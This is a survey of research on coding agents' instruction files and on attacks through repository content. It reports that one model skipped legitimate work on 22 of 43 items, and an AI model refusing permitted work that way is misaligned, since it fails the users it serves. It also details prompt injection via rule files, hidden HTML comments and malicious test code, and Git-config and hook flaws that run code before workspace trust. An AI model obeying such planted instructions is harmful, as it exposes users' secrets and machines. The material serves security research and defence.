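*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four combinations of agent and model on 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python projects. The tasks were bug fixes and new features based on real changes to those projects, and an agent succeeded if its code passed a set of tests. Each agent attempted every task with no instruction file, with one written by its own model, and with the one written by the project's developers.

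| Agent and model | Success: no file | Success: model-written | Success: developer-written | Cost per task, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15, $1.33, $1.30 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38, $0.57, $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5.1 Mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18, $0.20, $0.19 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13, $0.15, $0.15 |

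On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by about two percentage points, and the model-written files lowered it by about two. Either change could easily be due to chance. The four-point gap between the two kinds of file is less likely to be, though it is only just statistically significant. Costs rose much more clearly, by an average of 19% with the developers' files and 23% with the model-written ones. On another 300 tasks from well-known projects, model-written files raised costs by 20% and left the success rate almost unchanged.

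The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and searched more of the project, which is sensible but takes extra steps. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing advice from the model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost on the 138 tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37 per task, with no significant change in success.

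Most model-written files also included an overview of the project, but agents with an instruction file didn't reach the code that needed changing any faster. The overviews probably repeated what the agents could read elsewhere. When the researchers deleted the projects' other documentation, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files.

### Why the studies disagree

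Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found instead that the files reduced running time and output tokens. They ran Codex on 124 small tasks from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, or 28.6%, and the median number of output tokens fell by 16.6%. They did not test whether the code worked, but they checked 50 of the results to rule out obvious failures.

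The choice of measure explains some of the disagreement. The median total number of tokens, which includes everything the model reads, rose by about 1%, but the mean fell by about 10%. The file therefore probably saved money overall, mainly by preventing a few very long runs. The tasks and files also differed. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines, and kept only projects whose instruction files covered conventions, structure and purpose. Finding the code to change may take up more of a small task, so good directions could save proportionally more.

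A single useful line can also matter more than the rest of the file. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three projects. One project had a file warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt and took about 45 minutes. With the file, it ran the suite 2.4 times and took about 34 minutes. The result comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no similar reduction.

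Neither agent's success rate changed measurably in Khatri's study. The study had at most 17 tasks per agent, so it would often have missed even a large effect. But Khatri also examined attempts that had narrowly failed, and found that the agents had generally made design or coding mistakes that no fact in an instruction file would have prevented.

Weaker agents may gain more from repository guidance. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (Shepard and Albrecht, 2026) reports that a small open model solved 25.5% of tasks without guidance, 28.3% with a basic model-written guide and 33.0% with a refined one. To refine the guide, a model invented bugs in the project, tried to fix them and revised the guide where it failed. With the refined guide, the agent produced more testable patches, but the share of those that worked stayed at about 59%. The guide helped the agent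 reach the right file but did not make it better at fixing the code.

This agent could hold only 16,000 tokens of context, so it had little room to explore. The agents that Gloaguen and colleagues tested had more room, and most ran on stronger models. The weakest model they tested, Qwen3-30B-Coder, gained the most from the developers' files, about eight points. That fits the idea that added files help more when an agent is less able to explore on its own, though one result of that size could be luck.

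Success on a single task may also be too narrow a measure. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) compares projects that adopted coding agents and finds that code quality declined almost only in those that had committed no instruction files for the agents. However, teams that write these files may be more careful in other ways, so the files may not explain the difference.

### When the file is out of date

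Instruction files often fall behind the code. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Treude and Baltes that flagged possibly outdated references in the files of 23% of 356 projects. Mehtiyev and colleagues then measured the effect of three real outdated references by running Claude Code 732 times on 22 bugs, with the outdated line left in place, corrected or removed.

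One of the lines gave a test command for a folder that had moved. Agents used the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. The command found no tests, but Claude Code reported no error because the agents had passed the output through a second program to shorten it, and that program finished normally. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran no tests the first time it checked its fix.

The agents recovered and fixed nearly every bug, so measuring only success rates would not have revealed the problem. Sonnet 5.5 typically needed 5.8 tool calls with the correct command, and 7.8 with either the outdated command or none. Results for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 varied too much between runs to show a difference. No agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs, so the next session would have the same problem.

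Another outdated line did no harm. It gave the old location of code that none of the tasks required, and no agent went there in 84 runs.

Outdated coding conventions can do more damage, because the agent may never hit an error that reveals the mistake. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. When Claude Code and Codex added a feature, they followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

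Xu and Wu attribute this to the instruction hierarchy. The agent receives the file as an instruction and the code as a lower-ranked tool result, so an outdated file takes priority over the code it describes, and a malicious file would too.

Xu and Wu's remedy was to add a sentence to the user's own instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code when the documentation disagrees, and to report the mismatch. With this sentence, the agent followed the code in 91.4% of its choices, and every test passed. But the documentation was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet converted its old code, the same sentence could make the agent follow the old convention.

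A hook can help catch outdated files. *Codified Context* (2026) describes one that runs at the start of a session, compares recent code changes with the project's documentation, and adds a warning if the code has changed but the matching document hasn't. The warning gives the agent a reason to check the document but does not correct it.

### Timestamps

There is less evidence on timestamps, and neither of the main studies tested coding agents. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which an earlier tool result, such as a share price, might have gone out of date. It scored how often each model agreed with people about whether to call the tool again; guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored above 65%, and most models called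 tools more often, even for information that rarely changes. These models are now old, and the study measured agreement with human preferences, not whether the answers were correct.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, tested five newer models on invented conversations in Chinese. In one, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, then returns on 5 June to ask how to spend the evening. When the models had only a clock tool, they treated the past appointment as upcoming in 71 of 118 cases. Putting the current date in the prompt cut this to 28. In a nearly identical set of 123 cases, adding a note that gave the current date and said the appointment's date had passed cut the errors from 73 to zero.

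In about a third of the responses where Su and colleagues could read the model's reasoning, the reasoning included the fact that the date had passed, but the answer still told the user to prepare. A hook that adds a deadline should therefore compare the dates itself and state the result, such as "The deployment freeze ended yesterday." But models differed greatly, and this comparison may be unnecessary for some newer ones. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with only the clock tool, never made the mistake in 21 responses.

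### Adding facts in advance or fetching them

A harness can put a fact in the context before the agent starts, or leave the agent to look it up. Text added in advance takes up space even when the task doesn't need it, and text from a prompt hook accumulates with each prompt. A hook that adds 500 tokens per prompt will have added 20,000 by the fortieth. Adding only the date and branch might take 20 tokens per prompt, or 800 over the same session.

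Too many similar instructions can also make a model less accurate. *Progressive Disclosure of Agent Skills* (2026) compares loading every skill in full with loading only the one that seems relevant. With every skill loaded, one small model's score for choosing the right one fell from 1.00 with five skills to 0.125 with fifty. Loading on demand used fewer tokens and, on average, did at least as well in all but one set-up. However, choosing the skill took an extra model call, which often made the agent slower.

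Context length alone may matter less. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), agents used a fact as reliably when it was at the far end of a 128,000-character context as when it was beside the code they were editing. Agents denied necessary facts failed at exactly the work that depended on them.

The main weakness of fetching is that the agent has to recognise that it needs the fact. Four of the five models that Su and colleagues tested nearly always checked the clock when the prompt gave no date, but the fifth never did after the appointment had passed. A coding agent will probably look for a test command because it has to run the tests. It has no obvious reason to look for a rule against editing a certain folder, so that rule should be in the context from the start.

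Khatri compared always loading an instruction file with letting the agent fetch guidance, and found no clear difference in success. Claude Code solved 55.6% of tasks either way, while Codex solved 56.9% with the file always loaded and 52.9% when it could fetch guidance. The comparison is imperfect because in two of the three projects, the guidance available to fetch was at least ten times longer than the instruction file.

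Fetched facts can go out of date too. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), an agent working on an online shop reads that orders of at least 100 qualify for free shipping. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When the user asks whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent relies on the old figure and wrongly says it doesn't. Claude Code's reminders that a file has changed on disk may prevent such mistakes, and an agent can reread a value just before relying on it.

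Some harnesses combine the two approaches. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads some instruction files at the start and others during the session, for example when the agent reaches a file that specific rules cover. These rules take up no space in the context window until they are relevant, and the model doesn't have to look for them.

Text written by outsiders, such as a public issue, is safer for the agent to fetch when needed than to have added to its context automatically. A fact like the date carries almost no risk either way.

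## Repository text that gives instructions to coding agents

Programmers often copy a project from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and ask an agent to work on it. The copy, called a repository, holds the project's code, its documentation and often an instruction file such as AGENTS.md. The harness loads the instruction file as guidance. The agent reads code comments and the README (the page that introduces the project) only when it opens the files that contain them, and it is supposed to treat them as information rather than guidance.

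The user may not know who wrote the text in a repository. Anyone whose changes the maintainers accept can add to an instruction file or a README, and a stranger who owns the whole project controls both. The instruction file is the greater risk because the agent is almost certain to receive it and likely to follow it.

*Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes how two Linux projects use agents' obedience to repository instructions to catch careless AI contributions. NetworkManager's AGENTS.md instructs agents to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in any message they write to the project, and automated checks search for the word. The systemd project's file instructs agents to add a line to the top of the README, and a person must then remove that line by hand. If the line is still there when the contribution arrives, probably nobody has reviewed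 it. Both methods work only on agents that follow instructions from a repository.

### Hostile rule files in coding editors

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured how often coding editors follow malicious instructions in rule files, a kind of instruction file. They took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a suitable open-source project. They then added malicious instructions to the files, 314 in all, covering 70 known attack techniques. Their test software, AIShellJack, opened each project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, prompted the editor to make routine code improvements, and recorded the commands it ran.

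In Cursor's automatic mode, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On the one project that Liu and colleagues tested with every combination of editor and model, the rate ranged from 41.1% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83.4% for Cursor's automatic mode. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 69.1% of attacks succeeded in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot, so the editor mattered as well as the model.

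Three features of the test probably raised these figures:

- Both editors ran every command without asking the user.
- An attack counted as a success if the editor ran a relevant malicious command, even if it did not finish the job. In a sample that the researchers checked by hand, 89.6% of the successes were complete, which would put the top figure nearer 75%.
- The models date from May 2025, and developers have since trained newer ones to resist injection.

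The attacks were also fairly crude, and their success depended heavily on wording. In a smaller test of 20 attacks, some wordings almost always failed and others almost always worked.

The user's wording mattered much less. Liu and colleagues tried five requests, most of which did not mention the rule file, and 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded with each one. The editor found and used the file anyway, so a user can't avoid a hostile instruction file by not mentioning it.

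Asking the user to approve each command would stop some of these attacks, but an agent can also put harmful commands into the project's own code. When Liu and colleagues tested this, 88.2% of the attempts left malicious content in a source file, where it could do damage when the developer next ran the program. Users therefore need to review the code an agent writes as well as the commands it runs.

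The problem persists in newer agents. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, November 2026) describes a finding by Forever Security that a web page can save an instruction file to a user's downloads folder without a click. Codex obeyed such files in over 90% of tries, and Claude Code in about half. How serious this is depends on what the files asked for, since a model may follow a harmless request more readily than a request for passwords. A simple precaution is to avoid starting an agent in a folder that receives downloads.

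### Malicious code and the choice of task

In August 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested a different danger, code that does harm when the agent runs it. The harm occurs when the agent runs the project's tests or build scripts, as the user asked, without detecting what else they do. This is not quite prompt injection, because the model does not have to mistake anything for an instruction.

The researchers took 20 real projects in four programming languages and added code that would send a secret from the computer to an outside server. They varied the task, the style of the request, the guidance given to the agent and the location of the malicious code across 1,920 runs. The main tests used Codex with GPT-5.4, which could run any command without approval.

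An attack succeeded if the server received the secret. The researchers also measured the alert rate, the share of runs in which the agent explicitly warned the user about the malicious code or refused to run it. A language model judged the alerts, and its count matched the human count on 192 runs that people also checked.

| Task | Attack success | Alert rate | Task completed | Task completed and attack avoided |
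|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and run the project | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Run the tests and make sure they pass | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the difference between tasks as up to 4.5-fold, but the rates they report for running tests and fixing bugs differ about 5.3-fold. They call test-running a silent attack surface because attacks often succeed and the agent seldom warns anyone, giving about one alert for every five successful attacks. Alerts were even rarer when the agent fixed bugs or added features, but far fewer attacks succeeded in those tasks, probably because the agent ran fewer of the project's files.

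The attack sometimes succeeded even after the agent had read the file containing the malicious code. In runs without added guidance, the agent read the altered file in 72% of the test-running tasks and 86% of the installation tasks. The attack succeeded in 51% of the test-running cases where the agent had read the file, and in 26% of the installation cases. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent installing a project inspects its configuration, while an agent told to run tests treats the test files as things to run.

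That explanation is plausible, but the two tasks also differed in where the malicious code was. The installation task had it in a configuration file, where an odd command may stand out more, while the other three tasks had it in a test file. The location can't explain the gap between running tests and fixing bugs, since both used test files.

Adding security rules to the agent's guidance, such as a ban on running unverified code, raised the alert rate from 10.5% to 14.8%. Attack success hardly changed, at 22.6% without any guidance and 22.3% with the rules. Zhu and colleagues say the alert often came too late to stop the code. An alert that comes after secrets have left the computer can still prompt the user to change their passwords, but it does not prevent the theft.

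The harness made a large difference to how often attacks succeeded. In tests without added guidance, 44.7% of attacks succeeded in Codex with GPT-5.4, but only 13.1% succeeded in OpenCode, an open-source agent, with the same model. OpenCode also completed fewer tasks, so it may have avoided some attacks by doing less. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 12.2%, but the researchers recorded no completed tasks in its 610 runs without added guidance. Either the agent did very little or the check for completed tasks failed, so its low rate is weak evidence of resistance.

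### Two meanings of "vague"

Zhu and colleagues also found that very short, indirect requests lowered attack success from 25.8% to 20.5%. This appears to conflict with *AutoDojo*, in which Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was "under-specified".

The two teams mean different things by this. Zhu and colleagues kept the task the same and changed how the user expressed it, for example by leaving out details or using fewer words. Ma and colleagues meant requests that leave the action to outside text, such as an online to-do list, even if they are clearly worded. With no defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups of requests that left less open.

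Short requests seem to have helped mainly because the agent did less work. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a short request led to 37 tool calls instead of 52 and two test commands instead of six, and the agent never reached the malicious code. They also offer another explanation, that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the code. If that were the main reason, alerts should have become more common, but they fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.6%.

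The reduction came entirely from two of the tasks. With short requests, average attack success fell from about 29% to 13% for installation and from 51% to 42% for running tests, but rose slightly for fixing bugs and adding features. In those last two tasks, the agent always received the full bug report or feature request, so it had a detailed description of the work even when the user wrote little.

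Short requests are not a useful defence, because they also cut the share of completed tasks from 62.3% to 54.7%. The share of runs in which the agent completed the task and avoided the attack fell from 42.5% to 40.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports a similar problem in a test of a different defence. No attack succeeded under the standard system prompt, but the agents often put off financial actions when the request lacked details.

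The findings on tasks fit *AutoDojo* better than the findings on wording do, because in both studies the risk grew when outsiders had more say over what the agent did. Attacks succeeded most often when the agent was asked to run the tests, a request that lets the project's files determine much of what runs on the computer. They succeeded least often in bug-fixing, where the bug report describes the result the user wants.

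### How much hidden text is on GitHub

These experiments measure what happens after an attacker has altered a project, not how often attackers try to. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (November 2026), Nakibly and Babo looked for attempts in public text on GitHub.

They searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and comments. About 95 million came from a complete collection of the public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026. The rest came from a partial public archive going back to August 2025. They also searched the READMEs of the two million projects with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

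The researchers looked only for text that GitHub hides from readers but an agent may receive. Most of it was in HTML comments, notes that are part of a page's source but do not appear on the page. The search then narrowed in stages:

1. Software found hidden text in 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments.
2. Two language models in turn reduced these to 13,141 that seemed to address an AI.
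3. The researchers removed 7,890 whose hidden text came entirely from a project's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request.
4. They reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand and confirmed 2,281, or about 16 per million items searched.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Number | Share | Main authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | People who run the project |
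| Steering what an AI writes, such as the language of its reviews | 374 | 16% | Project members and contributors |
| Restricting agents or making them identify themselves | 345 | 15% | Project members and contributors |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | Outsiders |

Attacks were rare, at about one in 3.3 million items. Outsiders wrote 30 of the 43 attacks, and a single account posted another 11 in its own projects as bait for other people's agents. The most common goal was to steal passwords or other secrets that the agent could reach. Some attackers may have been security researchers, since six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that a flaw exists.

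Hidden text for AI was also rare in READMEs. Of the two million projects, 107 had any, and four of those contained attacks. These were two distinct attacks, each duplicated in a renamed version of the same project. One was an instruction for visiting agents to make a purchase, added by the project's own lead developer. The researchers found no attacks in another 250,000 READMEs from newly created projects.

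Most alarms are false because attacks are rare, as with the harmful requests that Anthropic screens for. Among the items that reached manual review, the second language model labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 of those 1,019 were. The model's input already included each item's title and the project's name.

Nakibly and Babo then gave the 43 attacks to five recent models, with imitation tools that recorded commands without running them. Four models never followed the attacks' instructions. The fifth, a small and fast model called GPT-5.6 Luna, followed them fully or partly in eight cases, or 19%. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the four that resisted, gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, so it did not do the legitimate work in those items either. Each model gave only one response per item, so the test could not follow an attack over several steps.

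These results are reassuring compared with the 84% in the study by Liu and colleagues, but the two studies cover different text. Nakibly and Babo did not count instruction files, code or visible text, and they call their totals lower bounds. The experiments by Liu and by Zhu used the kinds of file that the GitHub study left out. A hostile instruction file can take over some agents, but the GitHub study does not estimate how many such files exist.

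These attacks are rare, but some users are more likely to encounter them than others. Of the 43 attacks, 19 targeted projects run by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. A well-known company that lets agents read public issues should expect attacks, while a programmer working on a small private project is unlikely to encounter one. Hidden text also tends to stay online. In November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still there and unchanged, some of them in issues that maintainers had closed.

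### A project with no malicious code

A project can be dangerous even if its files contain nothing malicious. 0DIN's *Clone this repo and I own your machine* describes a demonstration by Mozilla's AI security programme in which a developer asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The agent followed the project's setup notes, and an outsider gained control of the developer's computer. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) also covers the demonstration.

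According to 0DIN, every file in the project would have passed review because the harmful code was never in the project. The agent did not ask the user to approve any command that looked suspicious. A person following the same notes might have been fooled too, but an agent can follow them quickly with nobody watching.

The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible, but a single success can't establish how often it would work. It also shows a limit to any check of a project's files. Setup instructions routinely fetch software from elsewhere, so even a careful reading can't identify everything that will run.

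### Reviewing files, showing hidden text and asking for trust

The simplest precaution is to review instruction files as carefully as code. A maintainer can refuse any change to AGENTS.md that a trusted person has not read. The files are usually short, so review takes little time, and it may also catch outdated lines. Review works well against an outside contributor who tries to slip in an instruction.

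Review by maintainers does not help if the attacker is a maintainer or has stolen a maintainer's account. The user then has to read the file before starting the agent. A project's popularity is a poor substitute, because attackers can use fake stars to make a malicious project look popular, as Zhu and colleagues note. Rule files from public collections are also risky, because users may copy them into a project without reading every line.

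Reviewers also need to check tests and build files, which are often much longer than the instruction file. Zhu and colleagues recommend a stronger automatic check of these files before the agent runs them, and a lighter check for routine edits. They did not test this proposal, but it seems a sensible use of limited time given how often attacks succeeded when the agent ran tests.

Another response is to show reviewers text that is normally hidden. Of the 107 READMEs with text for AI, 105 used HTML comments, which are visible in the README's source text. Only one used invisible characters, although warnings often focus on them, so a tool that revealed only those characters would have missed nearly everything. Flagging every invisible character would also produce many false alarms, because they have many legitimate uses, such as in emoji and in Persian and Arabic writing.

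A harness could instead remove HTML comments before the model receives the text. When Nakibly and Babo did this, none of the five models carried out any of the 43 attacks. But 98% of the hidden text they had confirmed in issues, pull requests and comments was not an attack, and removing it would break some projects' own tools. They recommend removing only hidden text that outsiders wrote. That is practical for issues, where GitHub records the author, but would not have stopped the README attack that a project's lead developer wrote. No treatment of hidden text helps against instructions or code in plain view.

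A harness can also wait to load a folder's instruction files until the user says they trust the folder. This protects someone who only wants to look at a stranger's project, provided that nothing runs before the harness asks, which has not always been true. It gives less protection to someone who wants the agent to do work, because they will usually say yes. Liu and Zhu both tested agents that already had permission to run commands, so a yes to the trust question would not have changed their results.

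A user's approval of a project can also remain in effect after its files change. A user may approve a project on Monday and download a hostile change on Friday. Codex already asks users to review a hook again when its definition changes, and a harness could do the same for instruction files by showing the changed lines. Users would then have a few sentences to review instead of a whole folder that they probably can't read. People would learn to click through these requests if there were too many, but most instruction files should change rarely enough to avoid this.

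For an unfamiliar project, the user can also run the agent on a separate machine or in a container (an isolated environment on the same computer) that holds no passwords or private files. The agent might still follow instructions in a hostile file, but it would have little to steal. Cutting off the network would block many attempts to send data out, though the agent often needs the network to install the project.

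## Flaws that run code while an agent opens a project

Workspace trust is a prompt where the user tells the harness whether a folder is safe. It protects the user only if nothing from the project runs before they answer. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly found coding agents that ran something from the project before then. In several of them, gathering a few facts for the context was enough to run untrusted code before the model received any input.

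In these flaws, the harness starts the program without involving the model, so they are not prompt injection. A hook that checks prompts usually runs too late, because the program can start before the user types anything. Even a perfect detector of malicious text would make no difference, because the attack doesn't depend on influencing the model.

### GitSpawn

The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven coding agents on 1 September 2026 and named them GitSpawn. The agents run Git in the background to check the current branch and which files have changed. Git has a performance setting that names a program to help it spot changed files, and it reads this setting from the project's Git data. Whoever prepared the folder could therefore choose the program,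 and Git would run it when the agent checked the project's status.

The program ran with the user's full privileges, so it could read, change or delete any file the user could. It also ran outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. The same was true of Codex, according to OpenAI's entry in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws (OpenCVE, *CVE-2026-19592*, 2026). Codex sandboxes the commands that the model requests, but the harness issued this one itself.

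GitSpawn works only if the folder arrives with its Git data already inside, as it would in a shared archive, in a synced folder or on a USB stick. An ordinary clone, the usual way to copy a project from GitHub, does not copy the source project's local Git configuration. GitSpawn can therefore affect a programmer who unpacks a client's archive and asks an agent to look at it, but not one who only clones projects.

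The table lists the eight findings, with their status when Manifold published.

| Agent | When the program ran | Status on 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, at startup | Before the user accepted the trust question | Fixed by version 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, cloud review command | Before the user accepted the trust question | Still vulnerable in 2.1.252 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust question | Still vulnerable in 0.21.0 |
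| Qwen Code | Before the user had logged in | Still vulnerable in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | Still vulnerable in 1.0.13 |
| goose | During its code review command, with no trust question | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Codex | During a background Git check | Fixed in 0.131.0 of the command-line version |
| Cursor | During a background Git check | Fixed; no version given |

The goose flaw shows most clearly that the model played little part in these flaws. Debian Security Tracker's *CVE-2026-72718* notes that the program ran before goose had contacted a model.

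OpenAI published two related flaws in the desktop version of Codex on the same day. One involved Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at fixed points and are unrelated to an agent's hooks. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026), the project's configuration could set where Git looked for these scripts. The other flaw involved filters that Git applies to files. Opening the folder was enough to trigger it, with no trust prompt, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026). OpenAI has fixed the desktop version too, and advised people who had not yet updated to avoid opening archives or copied folders that might contain an attacker's Git configuration.

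The vendors responded differently. In *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit*, the developer paddo (2026) reports that vendors marked five of Manifold's eight reports as duplicates, so other researchers had found the same flaws independently. Alibaba accepted the report on Qwen Code. xAI closed the one on Grok Build as a duplicate of an earlier report, which it had dismissed as "informative". The makers of Hermes Agent had not assessed the flaw after six attempts to contact them.

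Anthropic patched the startup flaw, but paddo found no mention of it in the release notes for the patched version or any later version. Fixing a flaw quietly gives attackers less information, but users who have put off updating have no way to know that the update is urgent.

### Why the same flaw came back

None of this was new. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, had the same weakness and fixed it in 2021 by running no Git commands until the user trusted the folder. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry, of the security company Sonar, describes finding it in Claude Code before Manifold did. Put together with Manifold's reports, the history goes like this:

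- **November 2025:** Anthropic released version 2.0.34, which no longer checked the project's Git status before the trust question. Nizry found that a later version, 2.0.50, still ran five other Git commands at that stage. One of them could run an attacker's program through a different setting, which names the program Git uses to verify signatures.
- **December 2025:** Anthropic had fixed this too, in version 2.0.71.
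- **June 2026:** Manifold found the original flaw again, in version 2.1.193. Anthropic patched it within days.
- **July 2026:** Manifold found that Claude Code's paid cloud review command could run a program through yet another setting. This path was still open on 1 September.

The flaw returned in large part because of how Anthropic fixed it. VS Code's fix was to wait until the user trusts the project. Claude Code now switches off the risky setting in individual Git calls, which protects only the calls it covers. The security company grith tested the original attack on one version of Git and found that switching the setting off stopped it, while a protection that Git's developers added in 2022 did not. grith sells a rival protection, but paddo also found that switching the setting off stopped the attack. In paddo's test of Claude Code 2.1.259, a harmless marker program planted in an untrusted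 project did not run at startup. paddo did not test the cloud review command.

But a developer has to remember to do this for every call to Git and every setting that can start a program. Anthropic added the cloud review command after the first round of fixes, and paddo points out that it lacked the protection. OpenAI's three entries involve three different settings, and Git has others.

Waiting until the user trusts the folder protects against all the settings, including ones nobody has thought of yet. The delay does little harm, because the model doesn't need the branch name until the user sends a prompt. But waiting offers no protection once the user agrees to trust the folder, and someone who received it from a colleague probably will. Switching off the settings still works after that. A harness should therefore do both, which is roughly what Nizry means by recommending several layers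 of defence.

The harness also has to check that it is running the real Git. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the security company Mindgard had found a flaw in Cursor. When Cursor loaded a project, it looked for the Git program in several places, including the project folder, so a project could supply its own. A clone does copy this program, because it would be an ordinary file. Mindgard had told Cursor about the flaw seven months earlier, and it was still unpatched.

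In about twenty versions of Claude Code, up to 2.1.83, a malicious project could also get past the trust question by including a file that pointed to a folder the user had already trusted. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), Claude Code relied on this file without checking its contents, so it could run the project's hooks without asking the user. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.84.

### Hooks and tool servers that come with a project

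GitSpawn has to be delivered in an unusual way, but a project's agent settings are ordinary files that every clone includes. Teams want this because a new colleague who clones the project gets the same hooks and tools as everyone else. However, anyone who can change the project can also change what runs on their colleagues' computers.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in Claude Code that came from these files. Anthropic fixed all three before publication.

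1. **Hooks.** A project could define a SessionStart hook that ran as soon as the user accepted the trust question. The question said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and Claude Code did ask before running the model's own commands, so Donenfeld and Vanunu expected it to ask about the hook as well. It did not. They reported this in July 2025, and in August Anthropic made the warning clearer.
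2. **Tool servers.** The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect an agent to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that provides such tools, and a project can list servers for the agent to start. Claude Code was supposed to ask the user first, but a project's own settings could give the approval on the user's behalf. The program then started before the user could read the trust question. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025. The catalogue number CVE-2025-59536 followed from this flaw, not the one with hooks.
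3. **Access keys.** A project could redirect Claude Code's messages to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent some of these messages before the user answered the trust question, and each contained the user's API key, the secret that gives access to their Anthropic account. Since December 2025, Claude Code has sent nothing until the user accepts.

The third flaw ran no code on the user's computer, but it may have been the worst for a company. Donenfeld and Vanunu found that an attacker could use a stolen key to access files that the user's whole team had stored with Anthropic.

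The fix for the first flaw was also incomplete. Anthropic had improved the warning, but Nizry reports that a project could still define a hook that ran before the warning appeared, along with a script for fetching an API key. Version 2.0.71 closed both routes.

Attackers have already used hooks in this way. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) mentions three malicious packages on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code, that installed SessionStart hooks for Claude Code. The hooks ran whenever the user reopened the affected project. A hostile hook can do anything a legitimate one can. If it runs on each prompt, for example, it could copy everything the user types or add text to the context. Adding text would be prompt injection, but by then the attacker can already run programs on the computer and has little need to manipulate the model.

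### Does trusting a folder mean agreeing to everything in it?

Anthropic treated these three findings as flaws, but it took a different view of TrustFall, which the security company Adversa AI published in May 2026. In *TrustFall*, Utevsky describes how a project could still approve its own MCP servers in Claude Code 2.1.129 once the user accepted the trust question. The user only had to press Enter, because "yes" was already selected. The server then started with the user's full privileges and could read files anywhere on the computer, even if the model never called any of the server's tools.

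Three other agents behaved in the same way and also had "yes" selected by default. They differed in what they told the user:

| Agent | Does the trust question mention the project's MCP servers? | Does it list them? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No |
| Claude Code | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | No | No |

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, the set of attacks the product is meant to resist. According to Utevsky, Anthropic holds that a user who answers yes to the question consents to the project's whole configuration, including any servers it starts. CVE-2025-59536 was a flaw because the program ran before the user had answered, whereas in TrustFall it ran afterwards, so the boundary had worked as designed.

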